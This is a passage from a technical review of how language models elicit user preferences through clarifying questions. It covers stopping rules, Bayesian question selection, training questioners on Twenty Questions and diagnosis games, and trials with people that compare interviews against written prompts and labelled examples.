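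Problem difficulty is a more likely explanation than model strength. Before it asked any questions, GPT-4o-mini's programs passed about 70% of the time on HumanEval, which left little for questions to improve, but only about 35% of the time on APPS. Current models are much stronger than either model in these experiments, so the benefit has probably disappeared on problems this easy. It may remain on harder requests, but these experiments can't show that.

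### The stopping rule

A policy should stop when the best remaining question is worth less than the effort of answering it. In Li and colleagues' objective, a question is worth β times the expected fall in disagreement, and the effort is multiplied by α. For the choir, β is 25. If effort is measured in minutes and α is 1, a question that takes half a minute has to reduce disagreement by at least 0.02 on average. For the shop, β is 200, so a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

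A policy must count what a question leads to as part of its value, or it will stop too soon, as the myopic policies did. Computing that value exactly is usually too hard, but it can't exceed the expected regret of deciding now, because even complete knowledge of the user's wishes could only remove that regret. For the ready-made filter, the expected regret is 30/8 = 3.75, so no series of questions is worth more than that. If every question costs more than 3.75, the developer can stop without planning further. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret in a similar way to model when people ask for clarification and when they act without asking.

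Information gain alone doesn't determine when to stop asking, because it is measured in bits and the person's time in minutes. Kobalczyk and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question from its information gain, but in their experiments they use the same penalty for every question and ask a fixed number of questions. They leave the decision about when to stop to later work. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for clarifying programming requests, discards candidate questions that fail a check on meaning or on program behaviour. After each answer, it either asks one of the remaining questions or stops, and it never asks more than a set number.

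Language models left to themselves often misjudge when to stop asking questions. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), models questioned simulated users about software they wanted. When a user gave vague replies, the models tended to continue for more rounds even though they were learning little. A developer could make a model stop after a few unproductive answers, but that rule would have cut off users in the study who revised or added to their requirements late in the conversation.

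### Wrong answers and missing candidates

The stopping rule works well only if the policy's beliefs are accurate. Suppose the organiser answers one question in ten wrongly. Asking whether she accepts all three kinds of address then raises the expected result from 5 to 7.5, rather than to the 8.75 expected if she made no mistakes. If she says yes, the probability that she wants the eighth rule is only 56%, because any of the other seven rules could have produced a mistaken yes.

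After a yes, a policy that assumes truthful answers will leave out the filter and stop, because asking again would add no information. If the policy allows for mistakes, asking again is worth 2.25. After a no, asking again is worth nothing, because even a yes to the second question would not make leaving out the filter the better choice.

The figure of 2.25 holds only if the second answer is independent of the first. If the organiser misread the question, she will probably misread it again, so the developer would do better to show her a few addresses and ask about each. Boutilier's model allows for mistakes, with a fixed 3% chance of a wrong answer in the experiments, but it also treats repeated mistakes as independent. Chajewska and colleagues turn each answer into a firm limit, so a single wrong answer can permanently exclude a woman's true utility. Wang and Boutilier also assume correct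 answers, and one mistake can invalidate their guarantee. More recent tests also leave out such mistakes. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user answers strictly from a hidden statement of what she meant.

A missing candidate is harder to detect. Suppose the organiser also wants to reject shared addresses such as info@example.com, because each singer needs a separate account. All eight rules accept that address, so a question about it has no information gain and no value. The policy asks its three questions, arrives at a single rule, calculates an expected regret of zero and stops. More questions about plus signs, double dots and Cyrillic letters wouldn't help, because the missing rule has a probability of zero and Bayes' rule, which updates the probabilities after each answer, can never raise it.

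Sampling makes such omissions likely. If one in twenty of the filters a model writes would reject shared addresses, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. The algorithm would then give a score of zero to a question about shared addresses, even if the model had suggested the question.

Chajewska and colleagues have some evidence that their method stops safely, because the loss it predicted was usually higher than the actual loss. But the women in the test came from the same study as those whose utilities shaped the prior. The prior might not cover a woman with very different views, and nothing in the method would then trigger more questions for her.

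The developer can protect himself by asking a few more questions after the point where the policy would stop. He can ask the organiser whether she would reject any other kind of address, and show her a few random addresses from the sign-up log. These questions have no value by the policy's calculation, but if her answer contradicts all the remaining rules, he knows that she has made a mistake or that the right rule was never on his list.

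## How are language models made to ask good questions?

A scoring rule can only rank existing questions, and it needs a set of possible answers to rank them against. Language models can supply both, but their unaided choices are often poor. Developers have tried three remedies. The simplest is a prompt that specifies what kind of question to ask. Another is a separate statistical model that tracks what the user probably wants. The third, which takes the most resources, is to train the language model on practice interviews.

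### Prompting

Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the domain and the conversation so far, and told it to write a question that was informative but easy to answer. Their three versions differ only in what the prompt requests. For news articles, the version that invents cases might describe an article on fusion cuisine and ask whether the participant is interested. The yes-or-no version might ask whether she enjoys articles about health and wellness, and the open version might ask what she does in her free time and why.

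Each form of question would help the choir's organiser in a different way. "Would you accept o'brien@example.com?" settles one address and may remind her of a kind she had forgotten. "Should the form accept apostrophes?" covers every such address and takes one word to answer. "What has gone wrong with sign-ups before?" takes longer to answer and may produce nothing useful, but it might reveal that two singers share an address, which a list of special characters would not. In the trial, open questions did at least as well as labelling and written prompts in all three domains, but for email addresses only questions about invented cases did significantly better than asking nothing.

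In early experiments, Li and colleagues also let people talk freely with the model. The model repeated itself, became incoherent, or kept following up on the latest answer until its questions no longer related to the task. Restricting it to one type of question reduced these problems.

It is hard to notice when a model gets stuck on one topic, because each follow-up seems sensible. If the organiser mentions a singer from Sofia, the model may ask about Bulgarian letters, then Serbian ones, then Ukrainian ones. If a yes to Bulgarian letters makes a yes to Serbian ones 95% likely, the second question provides only 0.29 bits of information. A question about plus signs provides a full bit if the developer thinks the organiser is equally likely to say yes or no. The model is prompted to ask an informative question, but no step in the procedure calculates how much information a question would provide.

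A checklist of topics would keep the model moving from one topic to the next, but it would miss questions that arise from the person's answers. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give the example of a recruiter who asks only about past employers and whether the candidate knows Python. If the candidate turns out to have worked at NASA, that raises questions that no checklist would contain.

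Without a checklist, the topics a model asks about depend on what it rates as worth knowing, and models differ widely in this. De Lima and Yang tested 11 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model whether each of 142 short arguments about controversial topics was worth pursuing, given one of 71 objectives. The score was the probability the model assigned to "Yes". For most pairs of models, the correlation between their scores was between 0.2 and 0.6.

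One argument was that a multi-party system makes majorities harder to reach. All 11 models gave it a high score when the objective concerned multi-party systems. When the objective was a case against collectivism, three models from the Llama and Gemma families scored it at 0.97 or more, while all three Qwen models scored it near zero. The test used ready-made arguments with no conversation before them, so it doesn't show how far real interviews would diverge. But replacing the model behind a prompted interviewer will probably change the topics it raises, even if the prompt stays the same.

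### Adding a statistical model

In a hybrid system, a statistical model can choose the question and leave the language model to word it. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such system, OPEN. It explicitly optimises the choice of question, which the prompted interviewers in the original elicitation framework did not do.

The language model first identifies the features that may matter in the domain. Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that selects experiments by how informative they are expected to be, then picks a query about those features, and the language model turns the query into an ordinary question. If the organiser wanted help booking rooms, the features might be warmth, price and a piano. If the greatest uncertainty was about how much extra she would pay for warmth, the question might be, "Would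 you rather have a warm room for £40 or a cold one for £20?"

In user studies, OPEN did better than existing methods that relied on a language model or on experimental design. Its weak point is the list of features the language model produces. If that list leaves out acoustics, the statistical part cannot choose questions about them, just as a policy cannot choose questions about a rule missing from its list of candidates.

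BED-LLM, a 2025 method by Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, uses the language model as the statistical model. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues reimplemented it in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) for Twenty Questions, a game in which the player has 20 yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden target. The method resembles the sampling algorithm in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, with possible targets in place of possible solutions. It discards targets that conflict with earlier answers and has the language model list more if too few are left.

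For each question and target, the model estimates the probability of a yes rather than giving a single answer. This works better than counting how evenly the answers divide the candidates. Suppose ten animals remain. The answer to "Is it a mammal?" is certainly yes for five of them and certainly no for the other five, so the question gains a full bit of information. "Is it cute?" might have a 50% chance of a yes for each of the ten. The answers would again divide about evenly, but they wouldn't help identify the animal, so the gain is zero. The developer would likewise learn little by asking the organiser whether she is strict about email addresses.

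BED-LLM's results in later comparisons are mixed. When Hartmann and colleagues tried it on a model with 14 billion parameters, it beat their own trained questioner at identifying plants, but at identifying animals it did worse than the same model without BED-LLM. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, found that BED-LLM did modestly better than a model that reasoned before each question, but in some categories it did worse than the model without reasoning. It also took 2,376 seconds per game, compared with 39 for their trained questioner. Both comparisons come from researchers with a rival method, and both used small models. A small model may list the wrong animals and misjudge the answers, which would make BED-LLM's calculation less accurate, so the method may well do better with a stronger model.

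### Turning remarks into comparisons

A statistical model can also help to interpret the answers. In *LILO*, Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how to tune a system whose results only the user can judge. In the church hall, for example, the organiser can set the boiler, the fans and the vents, and each setting produces some combination of warmth, draught, noise and cost. She can tell when an evening has gone well but cannot write down a formula for it.

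LILO first asks the person about their general goals and tries a few random settings. The language model then looks at all the results so far and writes two more questions, which the person answers in their own words. Next, it compares pairs of results and marks the one in each pair that the person would probably prefer, based on everything they have said. LILO fits a Gaussian process to these comparisons. This statistical model gives every possible setting an estimated score and a margin of uncertainty, assuming that similar settings have similar scores. LILO uses these estimates to pick the next settings to try, and the cycle repeats.

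A single remark can settle many comparisons. Twenty evenings form 190 possible pairs. If eight evenings had audible fans and the organiser says she can't have any fan noise, her remark settles all 8 × 12 = 96 pairs of a noisy evening and a quiet one. If she instead compared two evenings at a time, each answer would directly settle only one pair.

The language model will mislabel some pairs, so the Gaussian process treats every label as uncertain. If g(y) is the value of result y to the user, the probability that a label favours y over y′ is

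Φ((g(y) − g(y′)) / (√2 λ))

where Φ converts a number into a probability between 0 and 1 (it is the cumulative normal distribution) and λ measures how unreliable the labels are. With λ at 0.1, a difference in value of 0.2 gives the better result a 92% chance of winning the comparison, and a difference of 0.02 gives it only 56%. A wrong label therefore shifts the estimates without permanently excluding the right answer, as a single mistake could in Chajewska and colleagues' method.

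Kobalczyk and colleagues tested LILO on ten problems, including car design and indoor climate, with eight rounds of experiments in each. It generally found better settings than methods that received pairwise comparisons or even the user's exact scores, especially in the early rounds. One message per round could do better than 8 to 16 comparisons or exact scores. The advantage shrank in later rounds as the methods using numerical feedback caught up.

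Another test varied how much of the work the language model did. When it proposed the new settings itself, the results were sometimes good at first but then improved little. When it gave each result a numerical score, the estimates were less reliable than those from pairwise labels. The language model was therefore most useful for interpreting remarks and comparing results, while the statistical model handled the search.

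The size of the benefit is uncertain because another copy of the same language model played the user and was given a written description of the true scoring function. Its answers could specify exactly which results mattered and how much, while the organiser might offer only a vague remark, such as "Tuesday was stuffy".

### Training on practice conversations

BED-LLM and LILO repeat their calculations during every interview. A developer can instead train the questioner in advance, so that the heavy computation happens only once. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) was an early step in this direction. It builds on self-taught reasoning, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts. Here the attempts are conversations in which the model asks clarifying questions.

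Dou and Liu (2026), in *TO-GATE*, argue that models that teach themselves to ask questions still ask irrelevant ones, and that the conversation can mislead the model when it writes its final response. They therefore train a model both to ask questions and to summarise the outcome. In the 2025 preprint of *TO-GATE*, one model asks questions about a task, a second plays the user, and GPT-4 writes a "gold" response for each combination of task and user. The method sorts the conversations into positive and negative examples, then trains the model to favour the questions and final responses from the positive ones. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference version.

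Dou and Liu report an improvement of 9.32% over baseline methods on preference-elicitation benchmarks. They measure success against GPT-4's predictions of what a given user would want, so the questioner may learn to ask for whatever those predictions emphasize.

Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, create training questions without judging conversations. They start with a complete profile of a film viewer, which might list favourite genres, favourite directors and a limited interest in animated musicals. Google's Gemini 2.0 ranks these facts from general to specific and writes a question to reveal each one. The procedure then deletes the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific. Each deletion yields a training example in which the model being trained sees the remaining profile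 and must produce the question for the fact just deleted.

During an interview, the trained model works in the opposite direction, starting from an empty profile and asking about genres before directors. Montazeralghaem and colleagues tested it with a second model that answered from the true profile or replied "I don't know". They report that the trained model recovered more of the profile than it had before training. Asking general questions first should also make an interview less likely to get stuck on a detail. Keeping earlier questions in the profile along with their answers helped prevent repeated questions.

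This method teaches the model to ask for the information that profiles usually contain. A language model wrote the profiles by summarising people's film ratings, so a preference that the ratings don't reveal never leads to a question. The training also gives no extra credit for a fact that would change the recommendation.

### Rewarding information gain

Reinforcement learning can score the questions directly. Hartmann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on Twenty Questions with 1,000 targets from 20 categories, such as fruit, furniture and rivers. A larger Qwen model, given the target, answered their questions. The questioner generated eight continuations from a given point in a game. The training algorithm scored each one and made those scoring above average more likely.

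The score has two parts. The first is the expected information gain of the next question, calculated much as in BED-LLM and scaled between 0 and 1. The second depends on the next three turns, where a correct guess adds 5 points and any other question subtracts 1. Later turns count for slightly less, and the sum of the points from these turns is divided by 2.71 to keep the two parts on a similar scale. A question that splits the candidates perfectly but leads to no correct guess within three turns scores 1 − 1 = 0. A question with no information gain that leads to a correct guess on the third turn scores about 0.8. Information gain therefore determines which continuation is better early in a game, when no correct guess comes within three turns, while the guesses matter more later.

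Training more than doubled the smaller model's success rate on animals and plants, two categories it had not practised on. The larger model gained 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. But some of the smaller model's gain may not come from better questions. It rarely made specific guesses at first, so Hartmann and colleagues began with the guessing reward alone, and the trained model made them earlier. They leave separating the effects of the two rewards to later work.

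Some earlier methods used the questioner's own beliefs to calculate a question's information gain. If a model can't think of many plants, it will misjudge which questions divide them. Kriz and colleagues avoid this by fixing a list of 200 animals in advance and having GPT-5 estimate the probability of "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each animal and question. A small model, Gemma-4-E4B, writes out its reasoning and then a question, and the reward is the question's expected information gain over the list. Neither the list nor GPT-5's estimates are needed after training.

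Using the expected gain keeps luck out of the reward. With 200 animals left, "Is it a giraffe?" gains 7.6 bits if the answer is yes and almost nothing otherwise, or 0.045 bits on average. A reward based on the actual gain would occasionally be high for this question. The model trained on expected gains solved 43.3% of animal games, compared with 34.0% for the one trained on actual gains. It also did better on plants and countries, but worse on celebrities, solving 17.3% compared with 23.3%.

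Reasoning before asking helped the model only after training. When Kriz and colleagues let the untrained model reason first, it solved fewer games in every category. A version trained to ask without reasoning improved on animals but got worse on plants. The version trained with reasoning had the highest success rate on animals, plants, celebrities and countries, although its training games covered only animals.

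The fixed list is also the method's main weakness. Kriz and colleagues trained one model on a varied list of 100 animals and another on a list of 100 mammals. "Is it a mammal?" provides no information when every animal on the list is a mammal, so training did not encourage the second model to ask it. In games with animals of all kinds, the second model solved 16.7%, compared with 41.3% for the first.

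Kriz and colleagues also tried to train the model to plan ahead. They built a game with 32 diseases, 24 disease tests and one further test. Only eight of the disease tests work in any given game, and the further test shows which eight. It provides no information about the disease, so a reward for immediate information gives no credit for using it. A model trained on that reward identified the disease in 30.2% of cases after five tests. A model trained on the gain over two steps learned to start with the further test and identified the disease in 75.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run. In ordinary Twenty Questions, rewarding two steps instead of one added less than 0.02 bits per question over the next three questions.

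### Imitating a Bayesian agent

The experiments in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* train Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to copy a teacher instead of to maximize a reward. The teacher is a small program that keeps a probability distribution over what it doesn't know, updates it after each answer, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. The model learns to reproduce what the teacher wrote in several thousand practice games, in which a fixed program plays the user.

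The student practised three tasks separately. In the first, it has 18 queries to work out the wiring of three hidden circuits. In the second, it asks a simulated viewer to compare pairs of films, then recommends one of 40 others. In the third, it guesses a secret word from a list of 40, with feedback on each letter. One group of students learned only the teacher's questions and final answers. Another group also learned to write down the teacher's current beliefs before each question:

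| Task | Untrained model | Questions only | Beliefs and questions | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits: games solved | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Films: best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Secret word: average attempts | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

On circuits, the answers to the queries make up most of the solution, so written beliefs add little. On films, the student has to infer the viewer's tastes from ten comparisons and apply them to films it didn't ask about. In a further test, students that had learned only the questions did no better when given the teacher's questions instead of their own. But an optimal program that made the recommendation from the student's own questions and answers recovered much of the teacher's success, so the student had asked for much of the right information but failed to use it.

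An elicitation policy hands its specification to a separate learner, so a questioner that can't draw conclusions from the answers may still be good enough if the learner can. But if the questioner has to decide when to stop, or write a summary for the learner, it needs to be able to draw conclusions as well as ask good questions.

Students of a teacher that asked random questions solved 42 percentage points fewer circuit games than students of the teacher that maximised information gain. Students of a 70-billion-parameter language model solved almost none, because they had learned to ask well-formed questions that were as poor as their teacher's.

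### Does the skill carry over to other tasks?

If asking good questions is a general skill, a developer could train a questioner on games that are easy to run, then use it to interview the choir's organiser. The evidence seems to conflict. Kriz and colleagues report that training on Twenty Questions improves clinical interviews. But in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, students trained on two of the three tasks did no better on the third than the untrained model, apart from random variation, and in one case did worse. Every student could do the two tasks it had practised.

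The clinical test in both Kriz and colleagues' and Hartmann and colleagues' work is MediQ, in which a questioner gets part of a patient's record and asks for more before somebody answers a multiple-choice question. Kriz and colleagues did not use their animal-trained model for it. They trained a separate one on games in which the hidden targets were diseases from MediQ's own list of answers. Hartmann and colleagues used the models that they had trained on fruit, furniture and the rest. These are the accuracies before and after training:

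| Training games | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday categories, 7B model | MediQ | 46.7% | 47.6% |
| Everyday categories, 14B model | MediQ | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| Diseases | MediQ, dermatology | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| Diseases | MediQ, other specialties | 84.8% | 90.2% |

The first two rows are not directly comparable with the last two. In Hartmann and colleagues' test, the small model decided when to stop and gave the answer itself. In Kriz and colleagues' test, the small model asked exactly five questions and GPT-5 gave the answer, which explains why accuracy was high even before training.

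The gains from disease games are also less certain than the percentages make them look. They amount to four more correct answers out of 95 dermatology cases and five more out of 92 others. Each gain is only slightly larger than its standard error, if we treat the two sets of results being compared as independent. The trained model's questions also led GPT-5 to assign more probability to the right answer in both groups, which makes a real effect more likely. None of the dermatology diagnoses were on the training list, so the model had not simply learned to ask about those diseases.

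The two findings are compatible because one involved more similar tasks than the other. Moving from a disease game to a clinical interview leaves the subject and the language of the questions largely unchanged, so a question about fever is useful in both. Moving from circuits to films changes what a question looks like, what an answer means and how to combine the answers. Hartmann and colleagues tested a case in between. Their models still asked questions in plain English but about a different subject, and they gained less than one percentage point.

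The training methods also differ. A student that copies a teacher's moves may learn a routine that works only for circuits, while a model rewarded for information gain can develop its own way of reasoning. Kriz and colleagues attribute their result to trained reasoning, and their model's success with new categories in Twenty Questions fits that explanation. But they did not test it on a task as different from its training as circuits are from films. The imitation experiments used only two training tasks at a time, which may be too few for the student to learn a general method. Those experiments also scored the student's own decisions, so a student could gather better information and still fail.

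Researchers could separate the effects of training method and distance between tasks by training one model with rewards and another by imitation on the same disease games, then testing both on MediQ and the circuit task. The same program would make the final decision for each model. If both models succeed on MediQ and fail on circuits, distance between tasks is the better explanation. If only the reward-trained model succeeds on both tests, training method is the better explanation.

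## Does it work better with real people than prompts or labelled examples?

Many of the methods described so far learned from simulated respondents, which don't get bored or forget their earlier answers. The fullest comparison using real people is the trial that Li and colleagues first reported in October 2023. Open questions from GPT-4 did better than written prompts on two kinds of task and about as well on a third, but the advantage was clearer when measured across the five-minute session than at its end. Later trials with newer models cover only parts of that comparison.

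### Design of the trial

Li and colleagues preregistered the trial, recording their plans for the experiment and analysis in advance. Each of the 388 participants had five minutes to specify one task using one procedure, then judged a fixed set of test cases. GPT-4 predicted those judgements from the specification.

In the news task, participants said whether they would like to read each of 16 online articles. In the moral task, they said whether it would be permissible for someone to steal a loaf of bread in each of 28 situations, such as when the person is hungry. In the email task, they said whether each of 54 strings looked like a well-formatted address. None of these tasks has a single correct answer that GPT-4 could have learned beforehand.

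The participants were divided among the procedures as follows:

| Procedure | Articles | Moral scenarios | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling random articles | 30 | – | – |
| Labelling a varied selection of articles | 31 | – | – |
| Writing a prompt | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Judging cases invented by GPT-4 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Answering yes-or-no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Answering open questions | 31 | 31 | 19 |

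Li and colleagues tested labelling only in the news task because they had no ready pool of moral scenarios or email addresses to label. Most participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment service, but the email task also included computer-science students, who may know more about address formats than the choir's organiser.

Personal information can improve predictions only if people disagree. The participants' answers had an average entropy of 0.77 bits per test case, equivalent to a split of about 78% to 22%. Nearly everyone agreed on some cases, so GPT-4 could do well on those without knowing anything about the participant.

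### How the scoring works

In pilot runs, Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 for a yes or no, but it sometimes gave the same answer for the whole test set. They therefore prompted it for the probability that the participant would say yes. Each prediction's score, p(correct), is the probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer. If GPT-4 outputs 0.8, the score is 0.8 when the participant says yes and 0.2 when the participant says no.

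The main measure also rewards speed. Li and colleagues calculated the average improvement in p(correct) after each minute, plotted it against time and took the area under the curve. Suppose the choir's organiser takes part, and one test article is about restoring a church organ, which she would like to read. These invented figures show p(correct) for that article under two procedures:

| Procedure | Start | 1 min | 2 min | 3 min | 4 min | 5 min | Area |
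|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns early | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Learns late | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Both procedures end with the same prediction, which is 0.30 better than the starting one. But the first reaches it sooner, so the area under its curve is nearly twice as large.

The area gives equal weight to every point at which a user might stop. That makes sense for users who may leave at any moment, but if the organiser is willing to stay the full five minutes, only the final score matters to her. The measure may also put written prompts at a disadvantage, because someone who spends the first two minutes thinking gives GPT-4 no information during that time.

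### Results

By the area measure, open questions did significantly better than written prompts on articles and email addresses, and about as well on moral scenarios. On articles, they also did significantly better than both kinds of labelling. At least one of the other two kinds of interview also beat the baselines on articles and email addresses.

The email result is weaker than it looks because written prompts made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information at all, so a procedure could beat them without helping much. Only the interviews with invented cases were significantly better than asking nothing. The harm from prompts could be due to chance, but Li and colleagues also found participants who had misdescribed their preferences, such as the one with the .com rule.

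When Li and colleagues compared only final scores, the interviews still generally scored higher, but the differences were not always significant. They conclude that the interviews reached a good level sooner and then levelled off, so a longer interview might not be worthwhile. A separate measure of how well GPT-4 ranked yes cases above no cases showed the same overall pattern, with smaller improvements and more variation. The trial had about 30 people per procedure, and fewer for email, so it could have missed a modest difference in final accuracy.

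The people who wrote prompts never saw GPT-4's mistakes, which affects how far the results apply elsewhere. In practice, the organiser would try her prompt on a few addresses, notice an error and add a sentence to fix it. The trial therefore compares an interview with a prompt written in one go, which is weaker than a prompt revised after testing.

Second, participants could look back at their earlier answers while they judged the test cases. Li and colleagues told them to trust their intuition if it conflicted with those answers, but could not check whether participants did this. If some participants used their earlier answers as a guide, the measured agreement is too high.

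The trial also doesn't show how well an interview could do under a better policy, because Li and colleagues did not optimise their objective.

### Effort and overconfidence

Participants rated how mentally demanding their procedure was, from 1 to 7. They generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no. Interviews with open questions predicted people best, but they weren't the easiest to answer because open questions take more thought.

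A poor interviewer can still waste a person's time. When Li and colleagues used the language model Mixtral as the interviewer, it asked one participant more than ten questions about post-apocalyptic fiction after the participant mentioned it. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about articles on how running helps people prepare for emergencies.

People at least seem to accept being asked. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 530 people from 52 countries about ways to adapt a chatbot to its user. On a scale from 0 to 100, acceptability averaged 74.2 for methods that use explicit information, such as stated preferences and ratings, and 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits.

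The participants who wrote prompts in Li and colleagues' trial also rated how completely they had covered their preferences. They did this once before they saw the test cases and once after judging them:

| Task | Before the test cases | After the test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Moral scenarios | 5.4 | 4.8 |

The second question was about the issues the test cases raised, while the first was about preferences in general, so some of the fall may come from the wording. Still, we would expect a fall if people overlook omissions in their own text. Interviews can remind them of what is missing. Participants said the interview questions raised more new considerations about moral scenarios and email addresses than about articles, where unusual cases are rarer.

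### Trials with newer models

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared written prompts with examples in a preregistered experiment using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each participant made 13 choices between two lotteries, such as a certain payment and a chance at a larger one. They then wrote a description of their preferences, with the choices still on screen. One copy of Claude received the choices, another received the description, and both predicted the same person's choices in 13 new pairs of lotteries.

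The experiment had 267 participants after exclusions. With no information about the person, Claude predicted 65% of the new choices correctly. The description raised this to 71%, and the earlier choices raised it to 74%. The difference between the last two figures is statistically significant but small, about two extra correct predictions for every five people. On average, two earlier choices were enough to match the written description if they came from the less obvious pairs.

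Ellis and Huang attribute the gap to the participants' writing. They had Claude write a description of each person from the same 13 choices, and predictions based on these descriptions were 73% accurate, about as good as those based on the choices. So a description could contain nearly all the useful information, but the participants' own descriptions did not. Claude's averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants', and referred more often to expected value.

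Examples helped most with people whose choices didn't fit a simple rule. Someone might prefer a certain payment to a gamble, but switch to the gamble when the chances of receiving either are cut by the same proportion. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such patterns per person. Each one lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points with written descriptions and by 2.6 points with earlier choices. An organiser with several unusual exceptions may likewise find it easier to judge addresses than to explain the exceptions.

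The experiment probably favours examples, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Labelling a dozen ordinary addresses won't settle what the organiser should do with a Cyrillic one. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and descriptions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When asked which copy of Claude should decide for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. An organiser's own view of whether to write a description or label examples is therefore a poor guide.

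Ellis and Huang did not include an interview. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues did in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), but they measured something different. Their program helps people describe a picture they want a model to generate. If somebody asks for a hiking-club icon, the program might ask what the main element should be and show a mountain, a backpack, a boot and a trail. It adds the chosen feature to a list the person can see and edit, then writes the final prompt from that list.

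In a study with 128 people, half used this program and half wrote their own prompts. Everyone had up to 15 minutes and could generate new images along the way. This makes the comparison fairer to prompting than Li and colleagues' trial, where nobody could learn from the model's mistakes. Participants then gave four ratings, each on a seven-point scale, of how well the system had understood and carried out their idea. The ratings totalled 21.84 with questions and 18.23 without, a difference of 19.8%, or about 0.9 points per rating. The people who used the program did not report a higher workload.

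The trials ask related questions, but their numbers are not on a common scale:

| Task | Participants | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles, moral scenarios, email addresses | 388 | Interviews, prompts and (for articles) labels | Predictions of separate judgements | Open questions better than prompts on two tasks, equal on one |
| Lotteries | 267 | Past choices and prompts | Predictions of new choices | 74% with choices, 71% with prompts |
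| Images | 128 | Picture questions and prompts | Participants' own ratings | 19.8% higher with questions |

The newer trials make it less likely that better models have removed the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 is far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023, yet what people wrote still limited it. But neither trial tests whether an interview by a current model beats both prompts and labels on cases that the person judges separately. A trial that did would also need a group that can revise its prompts after seeing the model's mistakes.

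Wen and colleagues also suggest that their questions helped people form an idea as well as express it. If so, the people who answered questions may have ended up wanting a different picture, and their higher ratings do not show that the program's questions revealed what they wanted at the start.

### Does the questioner change the answers?

Li and colleagues found no sign that interviews shift people's judgements, since interviewed participants and prompt writers answered yes about equally often across the test cases. But shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in this comparison. Suppose 50 out of 100 people would forgive someone who steals bread for a hungry dog. If interviews persuade 15 of them to condemn the theft and 15 of the others to forgive it, 50 people would still forgive it, although 30 have changed their minds.

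The comparison could also miss a shift in opinion on a single scenario. In the moral task, 91 people were interviewed and 30 wrote prompts. If opinion on a scenario is evenly divided, the difference between two groups of this size has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Averaging over all 28 scenarios would show a general shift towards yes or no, but not a change that affects only scenarios about animals. The prompt writers had also spent up to five minutes thinking about the task, so any effect of reflection alone would appear in both groups.

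For a stronger test, researchers could ask the same people about a few cases before and after the interview, and ask a control group twice with no interview. The first round of questions might settle people's opinions, so a third group should answer only after the interview. Researchers could also randomly assign people to interviewers that raise different considerations, to detect leading questions.

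Later work gives only indirect evidence. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a study of opinion interviews by language models, respondents rated the interviewer's impartiality above the midpoint of the scale, but people may not notice when a question steers them. Text and voice interviews in the same study produced distinct styles of response, so the form of an interview affects what people say even if their opinions stay the same. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites evidence that changing a model's standing instructions can greatly alter its behaviour and questions. Two developers using the same model could therefore expose users to different considerations.

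There is better evidence that questions change how carefully people check the result. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation, and the other half received the recommendation without any questions. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. One, for instance, was for a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the person needed it installed within one.

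| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |

Part of the rise in acceptance was reasonable. People who answered questions got recommendations that followed their stated preferences, while people who answered none got options picked at random, so the first group had fewer reasons to ask for changes. But better personalisation does not make a two-week delivery acceptable, and it may have distracted people from the error.

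People who answered questions accepted 60% of the recommendations with an error on a topic they had been asked about, and 43% of those with an error on another topic. They also named the error less often when it was on a topic they had been asked about (23% compared with 37%). The options again differed in how well they fitted, because Zheng and colleagues randomly picked the option for the topic without a question.

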